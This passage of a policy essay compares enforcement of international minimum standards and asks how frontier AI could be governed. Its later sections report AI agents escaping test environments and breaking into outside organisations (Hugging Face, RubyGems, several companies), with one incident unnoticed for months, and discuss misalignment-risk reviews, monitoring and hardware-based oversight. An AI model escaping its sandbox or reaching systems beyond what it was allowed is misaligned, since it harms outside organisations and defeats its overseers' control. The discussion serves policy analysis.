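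In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that this kind of exclusion had produced a race to the middle. Established open registers joined more conventions and improved their ships' records, though they generally remained laxer than traditional maritime countries. New registers with very low standards kept appearing. DeSombre gives some of the credit for the improvement to trade unions, whose members refused to handle ships without an acceptable labour agreement, so unions as well as governments could shut ships out.

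According to the memorandum's annual reports, inspectors detained ships in about 9.5 per cent of inspections in 2000 and 3.3 per cent in 2010. Since then the figure has mostly been between 3 and 4 per cent. The fall may be partly due to newer ships, because shipowners bought many new vessels during the trade boom of the 2000s, and new vessels have fewer defects. The figures since 2011 are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, because inspectors now visit risky ships more often and good ships less often. This should push the detention rate up, so it is a good sign that the rate has stayed low.

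Port inspections work best for things an inspector can see. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared two rules against oil pollution. One limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and many captains ignored it. The other required equipment such as separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all owners complied, because inspectors could check for the equipment in port and insurers could refuse to cover a ship without it.

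Other regions have set up similar inspection schemes, which leaves substandard ships fewer lax ports to use. But ships that never visit a strict port still avoid these inspections. Since Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried it to other buyers, often under obscure or false flags.

### Bribery: prosecuting competitors as well

In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), becoming the first country to make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Their foreign competitors faced no such ban, and until the late 1990s German companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that the law made them lose contracts. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) documents that successive administrations deliberately enforced the law weakly for two decades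 while pressing other countries to adopt similar ones.

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 set a minimum standard by requiring each member to make foreign bribery a crime. According to Law360's *Foreign Countries Have Strong Foundation To Fill FCPA Void* (2025), 46 countries have now joined. American enforcement increased sharply after the convention. Brewster argues that the convention made this possible by giving prosecutors a legitimate basis for pursuing foreign companies along with American ones, so they could enforce the law without putting American business at a disadvantage.

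Any company that lists shares on an American exchange must comply with the American law against foreign bribery. The law also covers foreign companies that further a bribe while in the United States. The German engineering company Siemens paid $800 million to settle an American case in 2008. When Washington Monthly later listed the ten largest settlements to date, nine of the companies were foreign.

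It is hard to tell whether the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) treats domestic and foreign companies equally. *FCPA Enforcement Against U.S. and Non-U.S. Companies* finds that American authorities brought more cases against domestic companies, but that foreign companies paid over four times as much on average to settle. This may be because the foreign companies were larger or had paid bigger bribes. An official French report in 2019 accused the United States of using the law as a weapon of economic warfare.

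Extraterritorial reach would have strengthened minimum standards if American prosecutions also pushed other governments to enforce their own laws. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman 2011) found that countries whose companies had faced an American case were twenty times more likely to enforce their own bribery rules. Britain and Germany seemed to fit this pattern, since both brought their first cases after American investigations of British Aerospace and Daimler.

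Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the test with official records from 29 countries and ten more years of data. They changed the analysis step by step:

- **Better data.** With the original method, an American case made a country's first prosecution about 4.5 times as likely, instead of over twenty times.
- **Later prosecutions.** When they also counted what countries did after their first case, the effect on a first prosecution fell to about 2.9 times. They found no statistically significant effect on later ones.
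- **Exposure to corruption.** Countries that export a lot to corrupt places have more bribery to prosecute, and they are also more likely to attract American prosecutors. Once Acorn and Allen took account of this, the American cases had no significant effect on first or later prosecutions.

The last result removes the main statistical evidence that enforcement spreads, though it does not prove that American cases had no influence. The estimate for first prosecutions is too imprecise for that, since it is compatible with anything from about half to four and a half times the normal likelihood. By the end of 2008, nearly a decade after the convention came into force, only ten of the other 33 original signatories had completed a case. Eight still had not by 2020, including Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. Acorn and Allen point out that a country with little trade in corrupt places may have few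 cases to bring, so a low number is not always a sign of neglect.

The weakness of this agreement is that a government can pass the law and then not enforce it against its own exporters. The minimum standard also depended heavily on the United States, which weakened its own enforcement in 2025. President Trump ordered a pause that February, arguing that excessive enforcement was damaging American competitiveness (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, *FCPA Enforcement*, 2026). New guidelines in June let cases resume but gave priority to bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or deprives identifiable American companies of business. The last priority is likely to favour cases against foreign companies, although a company's nationality is not supposed to matter.

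Britain, France and Switzerland responded in March 2025 by forming a joint anti-corruption task force. Law360 considers it realistic for other countries to take over some of the American role, since agencies from 62 countries had helped with successful American cases over the previous decade. But it is easier for a country to help an American prosecutor than to start a case against its own largest exporter.

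### Company tax: collecting what others leave

Governments competed for decades by cutting company tax. The average rate in OECD countries fell from above 47 per cent in the early 1980s to 23.3 per cent in 2021, according to *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026). In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a global minimum tax. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million and is meant to make them pay at least 15 per cent wherever they operate.

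Suppose a French group earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges 5 per cent. It pays €5 million there, which is €10 million less than the minimum. Three rules determine who collects the difference:

- The haven may collect the €10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax.
- If it doesn't, France, as the home of the parent company, may collect the money.
- If France doesn't either, a backstop lets other countries where the group operates divide the €10 million among themselves.

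The group pays €15 million in every case, so the haven's low rate no longer saves the group money and instead gives €10 million in tax to another government. This is why the system can work without unanimous adoption. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains that countries do not have to adopt the rules but have agreed to accept their use by others.

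Many low-tax countries have taken the money. By 2026, 14 of the 22 tax havens that Koch and colleagues identified had a domestic top-up tax, compared with 62 of all 218 jurisdictions for which they had data. Ireland kept its ordinary rate of 12.5 per cent and Hungary its 9 per cent, but both now top up the tax on large groups. Ireland expects an extra €5 billion from this next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, notes Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

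Pressure from investors' home countries seems to encourage jurisdictions to adopt a domestic top-up tax. Koch and colleagues found that a jurisdiction was about 8 percentage points more likely to have one when the share of its ten largest investor countries with the parent-country rule was 10 percentage points higher. They found no similar relationship for the backstop, which only 33 jurisdictions had adopted. They also found that average tax rates stopped falling after 2021 and rose slightly, to 24.2 per cent in OECD countries by 2025. The minimum tax may not be the only reason, because governments needed money after the pandemic.

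To isolate the tax's effect on companies, the OECD's *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after 2024, when the first countries applied the tax. The groups above the threshold paid higher effective rates, and the OECD found no statistically significant reduction in their investment or employment. The tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's company tax revenue, according to the radio station WDEZ. One year is too short to see whether companies will build their next factories elsewhere, and the largest multinationals may respond differently from groups near the threshold.

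The OECD (2026) separately estimates that the tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 per cent and narrow the differences between countries' effective tax rates by 19 to 25 per cent, which would leave most of those differences in place.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* draws a different lesson from the OECD's results. Tax increases were smaller and less certain for groups whose home country had no parent-country rule, so the paper argues that countries could have achieved much the same by taxing their own multinationals, as the United States had already done. But a smaller country that acted alone would put its multinationals at a disadvantage, which is the problem the agreement was meant to solve.

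Competition has partly moved from tax rates to subsidies. Suppose a company earns €100 million, pays €15 million in tax and receives a tax credit of €5 million. An ordinary credit lowers its tax to €10 million, so it owes €5 million in top-up tax and gains nothing. If the government promises to pay out any unused credit in cash, the minimum tax rules count the credit as income. The company has then paid €15 million on income of €105 million, and the 15 per cent minimum is €15.75 million. It owes €0.75 million in top-up tax and keeps €4.25 million of the credit. Singapore has redesigned some of its incentives in this way. Bermuda introduced a 15 per cent tax on large groups and then enacted new credits to remain attractive to them.

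The global minimum tax also leaves out smaller companies. Haufler and Kato (2024), in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*, model havens that compete for companies of different sizes. When the minimum is near 15 per cent, the modelled havens charge large multinationals the minimum and offer smaller ones a lower rate. Bermuda's new tax similarly does not cover groups below the threshold.

The largest exception is for American companies. The United States never adopted the global rules, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax aimed at countries that used the backstop against American groups. The G7 then asked for a compromise, and in January 2026 the 147 countries in the OECD's tax negotiations approved one. According to EY (2026), American groups are exempt from other countries' parent-country rules and from the backstop for financial years starting in 2026 or later, but they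 still owe domestic top-up taxes. The Royal Gazette reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the agreement a victory over "extraterritorial overreach".

The exemption rests on the United States having its own minimum taxes, and other countries with suitable laws can apply for the same treatment. It still weakens the pressure on havens. If the Cayman Islands, which has no top-up tax, charges an American group nothing, no third country can now collect the difference. The OECD has promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and to act if companies move profits to places without top-up taxes.

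### The four cases compared

| | Floor | Market condition | Equal treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking** | Capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets | Threat to access to New York and London | Same ratio for all internationally active banks | Capital rose from 9.3% to 11.2%, but banks exploited the risk weights |
| **Shipping** | Conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions | Port inspection, detention and bans | No more favourable treatment for non-members' ships | Detentions fell from 9.5% of inspections to about 3–4% |
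| **Bribery** | Foreign bribery is a crime | US law covers foreign companies listed there | US cases against domestic and foreign companies | Much stronger US enforcement until 2025, patchy elsewhere |
| **Company tax** | 15% effective rate for large groups | Other countries collect the missing tax | Same rate for all large groups, with an exemption for US groups since 2026 | Higher effective rates, with more competition through credits |

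The cases broadly support the idea that minimum standards work when large markets enforce them against outsiders. Shipping fits best, because any port can detain a substandard ship without waiting for the flag state or a single powerful country to act. Banking also fits, though pressure from large markets did more to get the Basel accord signed than to stop banks from working around it. Bribery is only a partial success, since American prosecutors could punish foreign companies but may have done little to make other governments prosecute.

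Equal treatment played a secondary role by answering the complaint that a strict rule would send business to foreign companies. American prosecutors pursued bribery much more actively once they could also prosecute American companies' foreign competitors, and American bankers had less reason to resist a capital rule that also applied to Japanese banks.

Countries can use access to their markets to enforce a rule only against those who need that access. Japan had the world's second-largest economy in 1987, but it was open to this pressure because its banks needed access to New York and London. The United States could resist the global minimum tax because other countries feared its retaliation more than it feared their backstop tax. A similar standard for frontier AI would be hard to enforce against a country that could resist in the same way.

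The EU tried to enforce an emissions standard on foreign airlines and failed, despite its very large market. From 2012 it required airlines to hold emission permits for all flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. China told its airlines not to comply, and Congress passed a law that let the US government forbid US airlines to take part. The EU gave way, and its rule has since covered mainly flights within Europe.

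That failure matters because banking, shipping, bribery and tax are well-known cases partly for having had some success. Suppose governments had tried 40 international minimum standards. Large markets enforced 30 of them, of which 6 succeeded, and nobody enforced the other 10, of which 2 succeeded. The success rate is 20 per cent in both groups, so enforcement made no difference. But anyone who studied only the eight successes would find that large markets had enforced six of them and conclude that enforcement explained their success.

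Changes within each case are therefore better evidence than the list of successes. After years of slow discussion, the other Basel Committee members reached agreement within a year of the American and British threat. The American bribery law kept the same basic ban after 1997, but prosecutors used it seriously only once American companies' competitors faced a similar one. Tanker owners had to follow two pollution rules and complied far more with the one that inspectors could check in port. None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment, but each shows behaviour changing when a government or company had less to gain from staying lax.

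## Can market access control how frontier models are built?

The EU cannot send inspectors into a Californian data centre the way a port can send them aboard a foreign tanker. Its influence over frontier models therefore depends on how much a developer earns in Europe and whether the developer can follow European rules there while ignoring them elsewhere.

### Comply, split or leave

A developer facing a new EU rule can follow it worldwide, sell a separate version in the EU, or stop selling there. The choice comes down to a comparison of costs:

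- *C* is the cost of following the rule worldwide, including sales lost elsewhere because some customers dislike the compliant model.
- *L* is the cost of following the rule only in the EU.
- *S* is the extra cost of splitting the product, which means maintaining a separate version for the EU.
- *R* is the profit the developer would lose by leaving the EU.

The developer complies everywhere if *C* is less than both *L* + *S* and *R*. The table uses invented figures in billions of euros a year, with *C* at 0.3 and *L* at 0.1 throughout.

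| | Comply everywhere (*C*) | Split (*L* + *S*) | Leave (*R*) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate version is expensive (*S* = 0.5)** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | Comply everywhere |
| **Separate version becomes cheap (*S* = 0.1)** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | Split |
| **EU profit then falls (*R* = 0.15)** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Leave |

A large market discourages developers from leaving, but it does not stop them from splitting, which means selling a separate version there. If *R* were 40 instead of 4, the developer in the second row would still split. Complying everywhere is cheaper than splitting only when extending the rule to the rest of the world (*C* − *L*) costs less than maintaining two versions (*S*), and that comparison does not include the size of the European market.

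### Which duties a developer can split

For some duties, such as testing a model during training, *C* and *L* are almost the same, so a separate version would save the developer very little.

Protecting a model's parameters from theft is also hard to limit to one market. Servers in Virginia and Frankfurt may run copies of the same file. If the developer guards only the Frankfurt copy, a thief can take the one in Virginia and use it against Europeans. To limit the protection to Europe, the developer would have to train a different model for that market. If, for example, that cost €1 billion, and protecting every copy cost €150 million more than protecting only the European ones, the developer would protect them all.

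A content filter is much cheaper to vary by market, because it works on each conversation. A company that applied the filter everywhere might lose customers who find the model too cautious.

| Duty | Can a developer limit it to the EU? | What the developer could still do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter dangerous answers** | Easily | Offer the model without the filter |
| **Finish safety work before release** | Easily | Release the model earlier |
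| **Report serious accidents to a regulator** | Easily | Tell other regulators nothing |
| **Publish a summary of the training data** | Hardly, since anyone can read it | Decline to answer further questions |
| **Test the model during training** | Hardly | Ignore a worrying result |
| **Protect the parameters from theft** | Hardly | Very little without exposing the European copies too |

The same test everywhere can still lead to different products in different markets. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives useful advice on making a virus more dangerous. It could retrain the model without the relevant material, which would make every copy safer, or use a filter to block such answers for European users only. If the rule requires only an acceptable level of risk in Europe, the developer can choose the filter.

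Even changes to a model's parameters may not spread beyond Europe. Developers commonly adjust a finished model with a short additional round of training, which costs far less than the original training. A developer could therefore make a more cautious European version without building a second model from scratch. Duties on the original training, the testing and the security around both are the most likely to have worldwide effects.

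### How often developers have stayed away

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research group GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that did not yet support enough languages. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than those that handled only text.

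The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented a release. That is mildly reassuring for the EU, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. The results are therefore weak evidence of what developers will do when they risk a fine.

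Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, so the difference between 11 and 7 per cent probably has more to do with their regulators. GovAI points to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. A developer that does not know what a rule requires cannot estimate *L* and may prefer to wait until it can.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although European programmers could build applications with it immediately. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. In the first five months of 2026, none of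 the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

These four companies seldom left Europe, as the formula predicts for companies with a lot of business there. But a simultaneous release does not show that European law changed the model. The developer might have followed EU rules everywhere, made a separate version for Europe, or found that the rules required nothing new. All four companies are large and American, so the figures may be a poor guide to Chinese developers or to start-ups with few European customers.

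### Why citing the Act proves little

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, has data on how 2,973 companies worldwide govern their use of AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13 per cent of them have a formal AI framework. Of those, 53 per cent cite the AI Act, and 47 per cent of the companies that cite it are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation regards this as evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

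About 386 companies in the sample have a framework, 205 of those cite the Act, and 96 of those 205 are from outside the EU, or roughly 3 per cent of the whole sample. About 34 of the 96 (35 per cent) are American.

Many of the 96 companies may be obeying the law. Hajdari says they have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company based in Chicago must comply if it sells AI systems in Europe. According to the same article, the North American companies that cite the Act are mostly technology and healthcare firms with a significant presence in the EU market. To show a de facto Brussels effect, the companies would also have to apply the Act's rules to customers outside Europe.

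A citation is also weak evidence of what a company does. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the foundation relies on public disclosures and survey answers. A company could cite the Act in a policy document without changing any of its products. Only 12.4 per cent of the companies have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to carry out those reviews.

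The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* supports the Act but accepts part of this criticism. It treats the foundation's data as a sign of growing influence but says the real test is whether people can challenge harmful decisions. It also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services. A better test of the Brussels effect would compare the same model inside and outside the EU, before and after a duty applied. Most of the companies in the sample use AI rather than build frontier models, so their policies provide very little evidence of how developers train those models.

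### Who signed the code of practice

Frontier developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it complies.

About 26 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by 1 August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach".

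Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first list of signatories had no Chinese companies, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are still missing from the current one.

The pattern suggests that the safety chapter was not especially burdensome for the leading American developers. They already tested their models for dangerous abilities and published plans for managing the risks, so the code may have required few changes. If so, the signatures are better evidence that the EU wrote down existing practice than that it changed how companies build models.

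Some developers also neglected the duty to publish a summary of their training data while the Commission could not yet fine them. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* says that some published only a paragraph or two. Anyone in the world could have read a full summary, so compliance would have been very hard to split by market. The developers avoided the duty by complying barely or not at all, a possibility the formula leaves out.

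### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

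Some of the questions were about how developers work before releasing a model. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said one topic was security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. Other questions were about outside testing and how developers monitor the use of their models.

Two incidents in July made the question about test environments urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

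Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the office could open formal cases against both companies that month or in January. They would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The cases would depend on whether those rules cover a model that is still in testing. The Commission says that developers must assess and reduce a model's risks from the start of its main training run until they retire it. On that view, OpenAI broke the rules by not reporting a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. Others disagree. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market.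 The lawyers Constantin cites argue that the research exemption covers testing.

Neither reading is obviously wrong, because the Act excludes research before release but also mentions risks that arise during development. The Commission's reading gives the Act much greater extraterritorial reach, since selling a model in Europe would bring the developer's conduct in California under European law for months before the first sale. Under its critics' reading, a developer could run a dangerous test in March and have no duties under these rules until it released the model in June.

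Even on the Commission's reading, its strongest power is over sales in the EU. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could respond to a restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. Suppose a developer earns €4 billion a year in the EU and replaces a withdrawn model after three months. It would lose at most €1 billion. If it put the chance of withdrawal at 10 per cent, the expected loss would be at most €100 million, which might be less than the cost of making its tests secure.

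The office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and technical expertise to use them fully.

### What the market does not reach

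The July incidents happened inside developers' own testing programmes, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. A model can therefore harm outsiders before anyone buys it. Using a model internally poses the same danger for longer. If a developer never offers its most capable model to Europeans, the EU cannot restrict that model by banning its sale.

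The EU could respond by attaching its conditions to the company instead of the model. A developer that sold any model in Europe would have to apply the same security rules to every model it trained, including those it used only internally. If it broke the rules, it would risk losing all of its European profit. But China and the United States forced the EU to retreat over airline emissions, and they might resist a rule about their developers' internal research even more strongly.

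Open-weight models pose a different problem, because a recall cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. The developer may also earn almost nothing from offering Europeans a free model, so *R* is small. If it leaves the EU by excluding Europeans from its licence, they can still easily download the files.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that restraint by companies with closed models lasts only until open models catch up. AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford University, rose from 5 to 96 per cent in about two years. Open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese developers, who distribute them through platforms based in the United States. The EU could still regulate European companies that build products on these models, but that would not affect a criminal who runs a model at home.

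Some developers of closed models also have little to lose in Europe. A Chinese company with a large domestic market might see no reason to spend €200 million complying with EU rules to keep €150 million in profit. If it left, it could keep building dangerous models for other markets. Fines would have little effect if it had nothing in Europe for regulators to seize, as the Clearview case showed under the GDPR. Research by Czerniawski, summarised in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), suggests that the AI Act will face the same difficulty outside the EU.

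The duties that developers can most cheaply limit to EU users also protect people in the EU least when limited this way, because attackers elsewhere can still harm them. If a developer filters answers only for EU users, an attacker in another country can use the unfiltered version to plan a cyberattack on a hospital in Lyon. About 5.5 per cent of the world's people live in the EU. If would-be attackers were spread evenly across the world's population, a filter that worked perfectly but only in the EU would stop about 5.5 per cent of them, and even fewer if some attackers in the EU disguised their location.

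### Controlling supply instead

A government can also restrict what its own companies send abroad. American export controls in June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and the widely available Fable. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

The US Commerce Department's action on 12 June interrupted access to two frontier models for 19 days, until Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By contrast, the AI Office had not opened a formal case four months after gaining its powers.

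An export control binds a developer because of where the developer is based. To avoid the order, Anthropic would have had to move its staff, computers and ownership out of the United States, because giving up its customers in one country would not have been enough. Such a move would have cost far more than losing the EU market.

The controls targeted only foreigners, but a developer that cannot check every user's citizenship cannot split its product between foreigners and Americans, so it may have to withdraw a model from both.

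A government could also use export controls to enforce a safety standard, for instance by allowing exports only of models that had passed certain tests. Domestic customers would benefit too, because the developer would be testing the same model it sold at home. American export law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. In principle, that could restrict how a developer's foreign employees use an unreleased model, which no rule based on European sales could do. It would not restrict the developer's American employees.

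Controls on chips take effect earlier than controls on market access. A developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, whether or not it sells the model, so a government that controls the supply can influence even internal research. Trager and colleagues' proposal to stop selling such chips to countries without adequate supervision relies on this. But very few governments could use chip controls. The United States is home to the leading chip designers, and the Netherlands to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Brazil and Kenya have nothing comparable to withhold.

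Supply controls also serve the interests of the government that imposes them. Europeans had no say in the US government's decision about Anthropic's models. If the US government thought a model endangered only foreigners, it could let exports continue.

Cutting off access to models also weakens Washington's leverage over time. A company in Munich that lost access to its model for 19 days has a reason to switch to a Chinese open-weight model, which it can keep running whatever Washington decides.

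## Who would detect and punish a breach, and who would retaliate?

Anyone can look up whether India grants patents on medicines. It is much harder to find out whether a developer in San Francisco tested its latest model properly, because the evidence is in the company's own files.

### What outsiders can check

California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, so anyone can check that a plan exists and what it promises, but it may promise little about the work that matters most. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that a compliance framework Anthropic had added to its main safety policy contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

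Companies can report incidents only after noticing them, so a 15-day reporting deadline does nothing about those they miss. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins at real organisations. The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. These revealed a fourth break-in, from January, which nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

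Outsiders may not know that a model exists. By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The public learned of it from the company's own risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The August report also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight claims that this risk is low. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

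In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After such a review, Anthropic could carry on under a treaty that required regulators to prove danger, but might have to stop under one that required developers to prove safety.

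The October review was also limited. METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone who read only that version would believe.

That month Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. The first results concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers.

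One of Anthropic's warning thresholds is progress at twice the pace from before AI began to help. In August the company told the public that it had not reached that threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so a legal duty that began at exactly two would lead to the same dispute over whether a developer had reached it.

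Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies, and Gyges thinks it would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. These are good reasons to appoint evaluators and guarantee their access by law. Voluntary review can still be useful, since METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, and preparing for its review exposed the January break-in.

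A law would not solve the scientific problem of checking safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims are too vague to verify and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote independently, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. The eventual standards should apply to the whole industry internationally.

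Evaluators can at least examine models before they go on sale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to an assessment of the AI agents they were using internally, but no Chinese developer took part.

### What hardware could add

A developer's computing use is easier to measure than its honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor developers or enforce limits through chips and data centres, and rates how close each is to use. The table shows six.

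| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud companies' records** | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now | Misses developers' own data centres |
| **Power monitoring** | That a site is running a very large computing job | Usable now, roughly | Cannot tell AI training from climate modelling |
| **Site inspection** | What equipment a data centre holds | Usable now | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
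| **Chip location checks** | Roughly where a chip is | Near term | Someone might build equipment to fake the signal |
| **Counters inside chips** | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |
| **Proof of training** | That a declared training run produced a given model | Needs research | Not yet secure or efficient enough |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a coded message from a server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. Since the signal has to go there and back, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

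Proof of training would work more like an audit. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in between. An inspector could repeat a few stretches of the training and check whether they led from one saved copy to the next.

These methods would help most with training that never leads to a sale. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house and use it to teach a smaller one that falls below a legal threshold. A rule based on sales might miss the large model, but a counter in the chips would detect it. Without a check like this, governments rely on what developers tell them. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify reported computing use.

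Developers could try to hide a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations to train, which a developer could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Cloud companies would have to share records to notice. Governments could also tamper with chips on their own territory. Ansari thinks inspectors don't need to make tampering impossible, as long as it leaves traces they can find later.

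Counters in chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. By then, chip manufacturing might no longer be concentrated in the few countries that could insist on installing them. Even a perfect counter would measure only how much a developer computed, so a regulator would still not know whether the developer had looked hard for dangerous abilities.

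### Penalties for states and for companies

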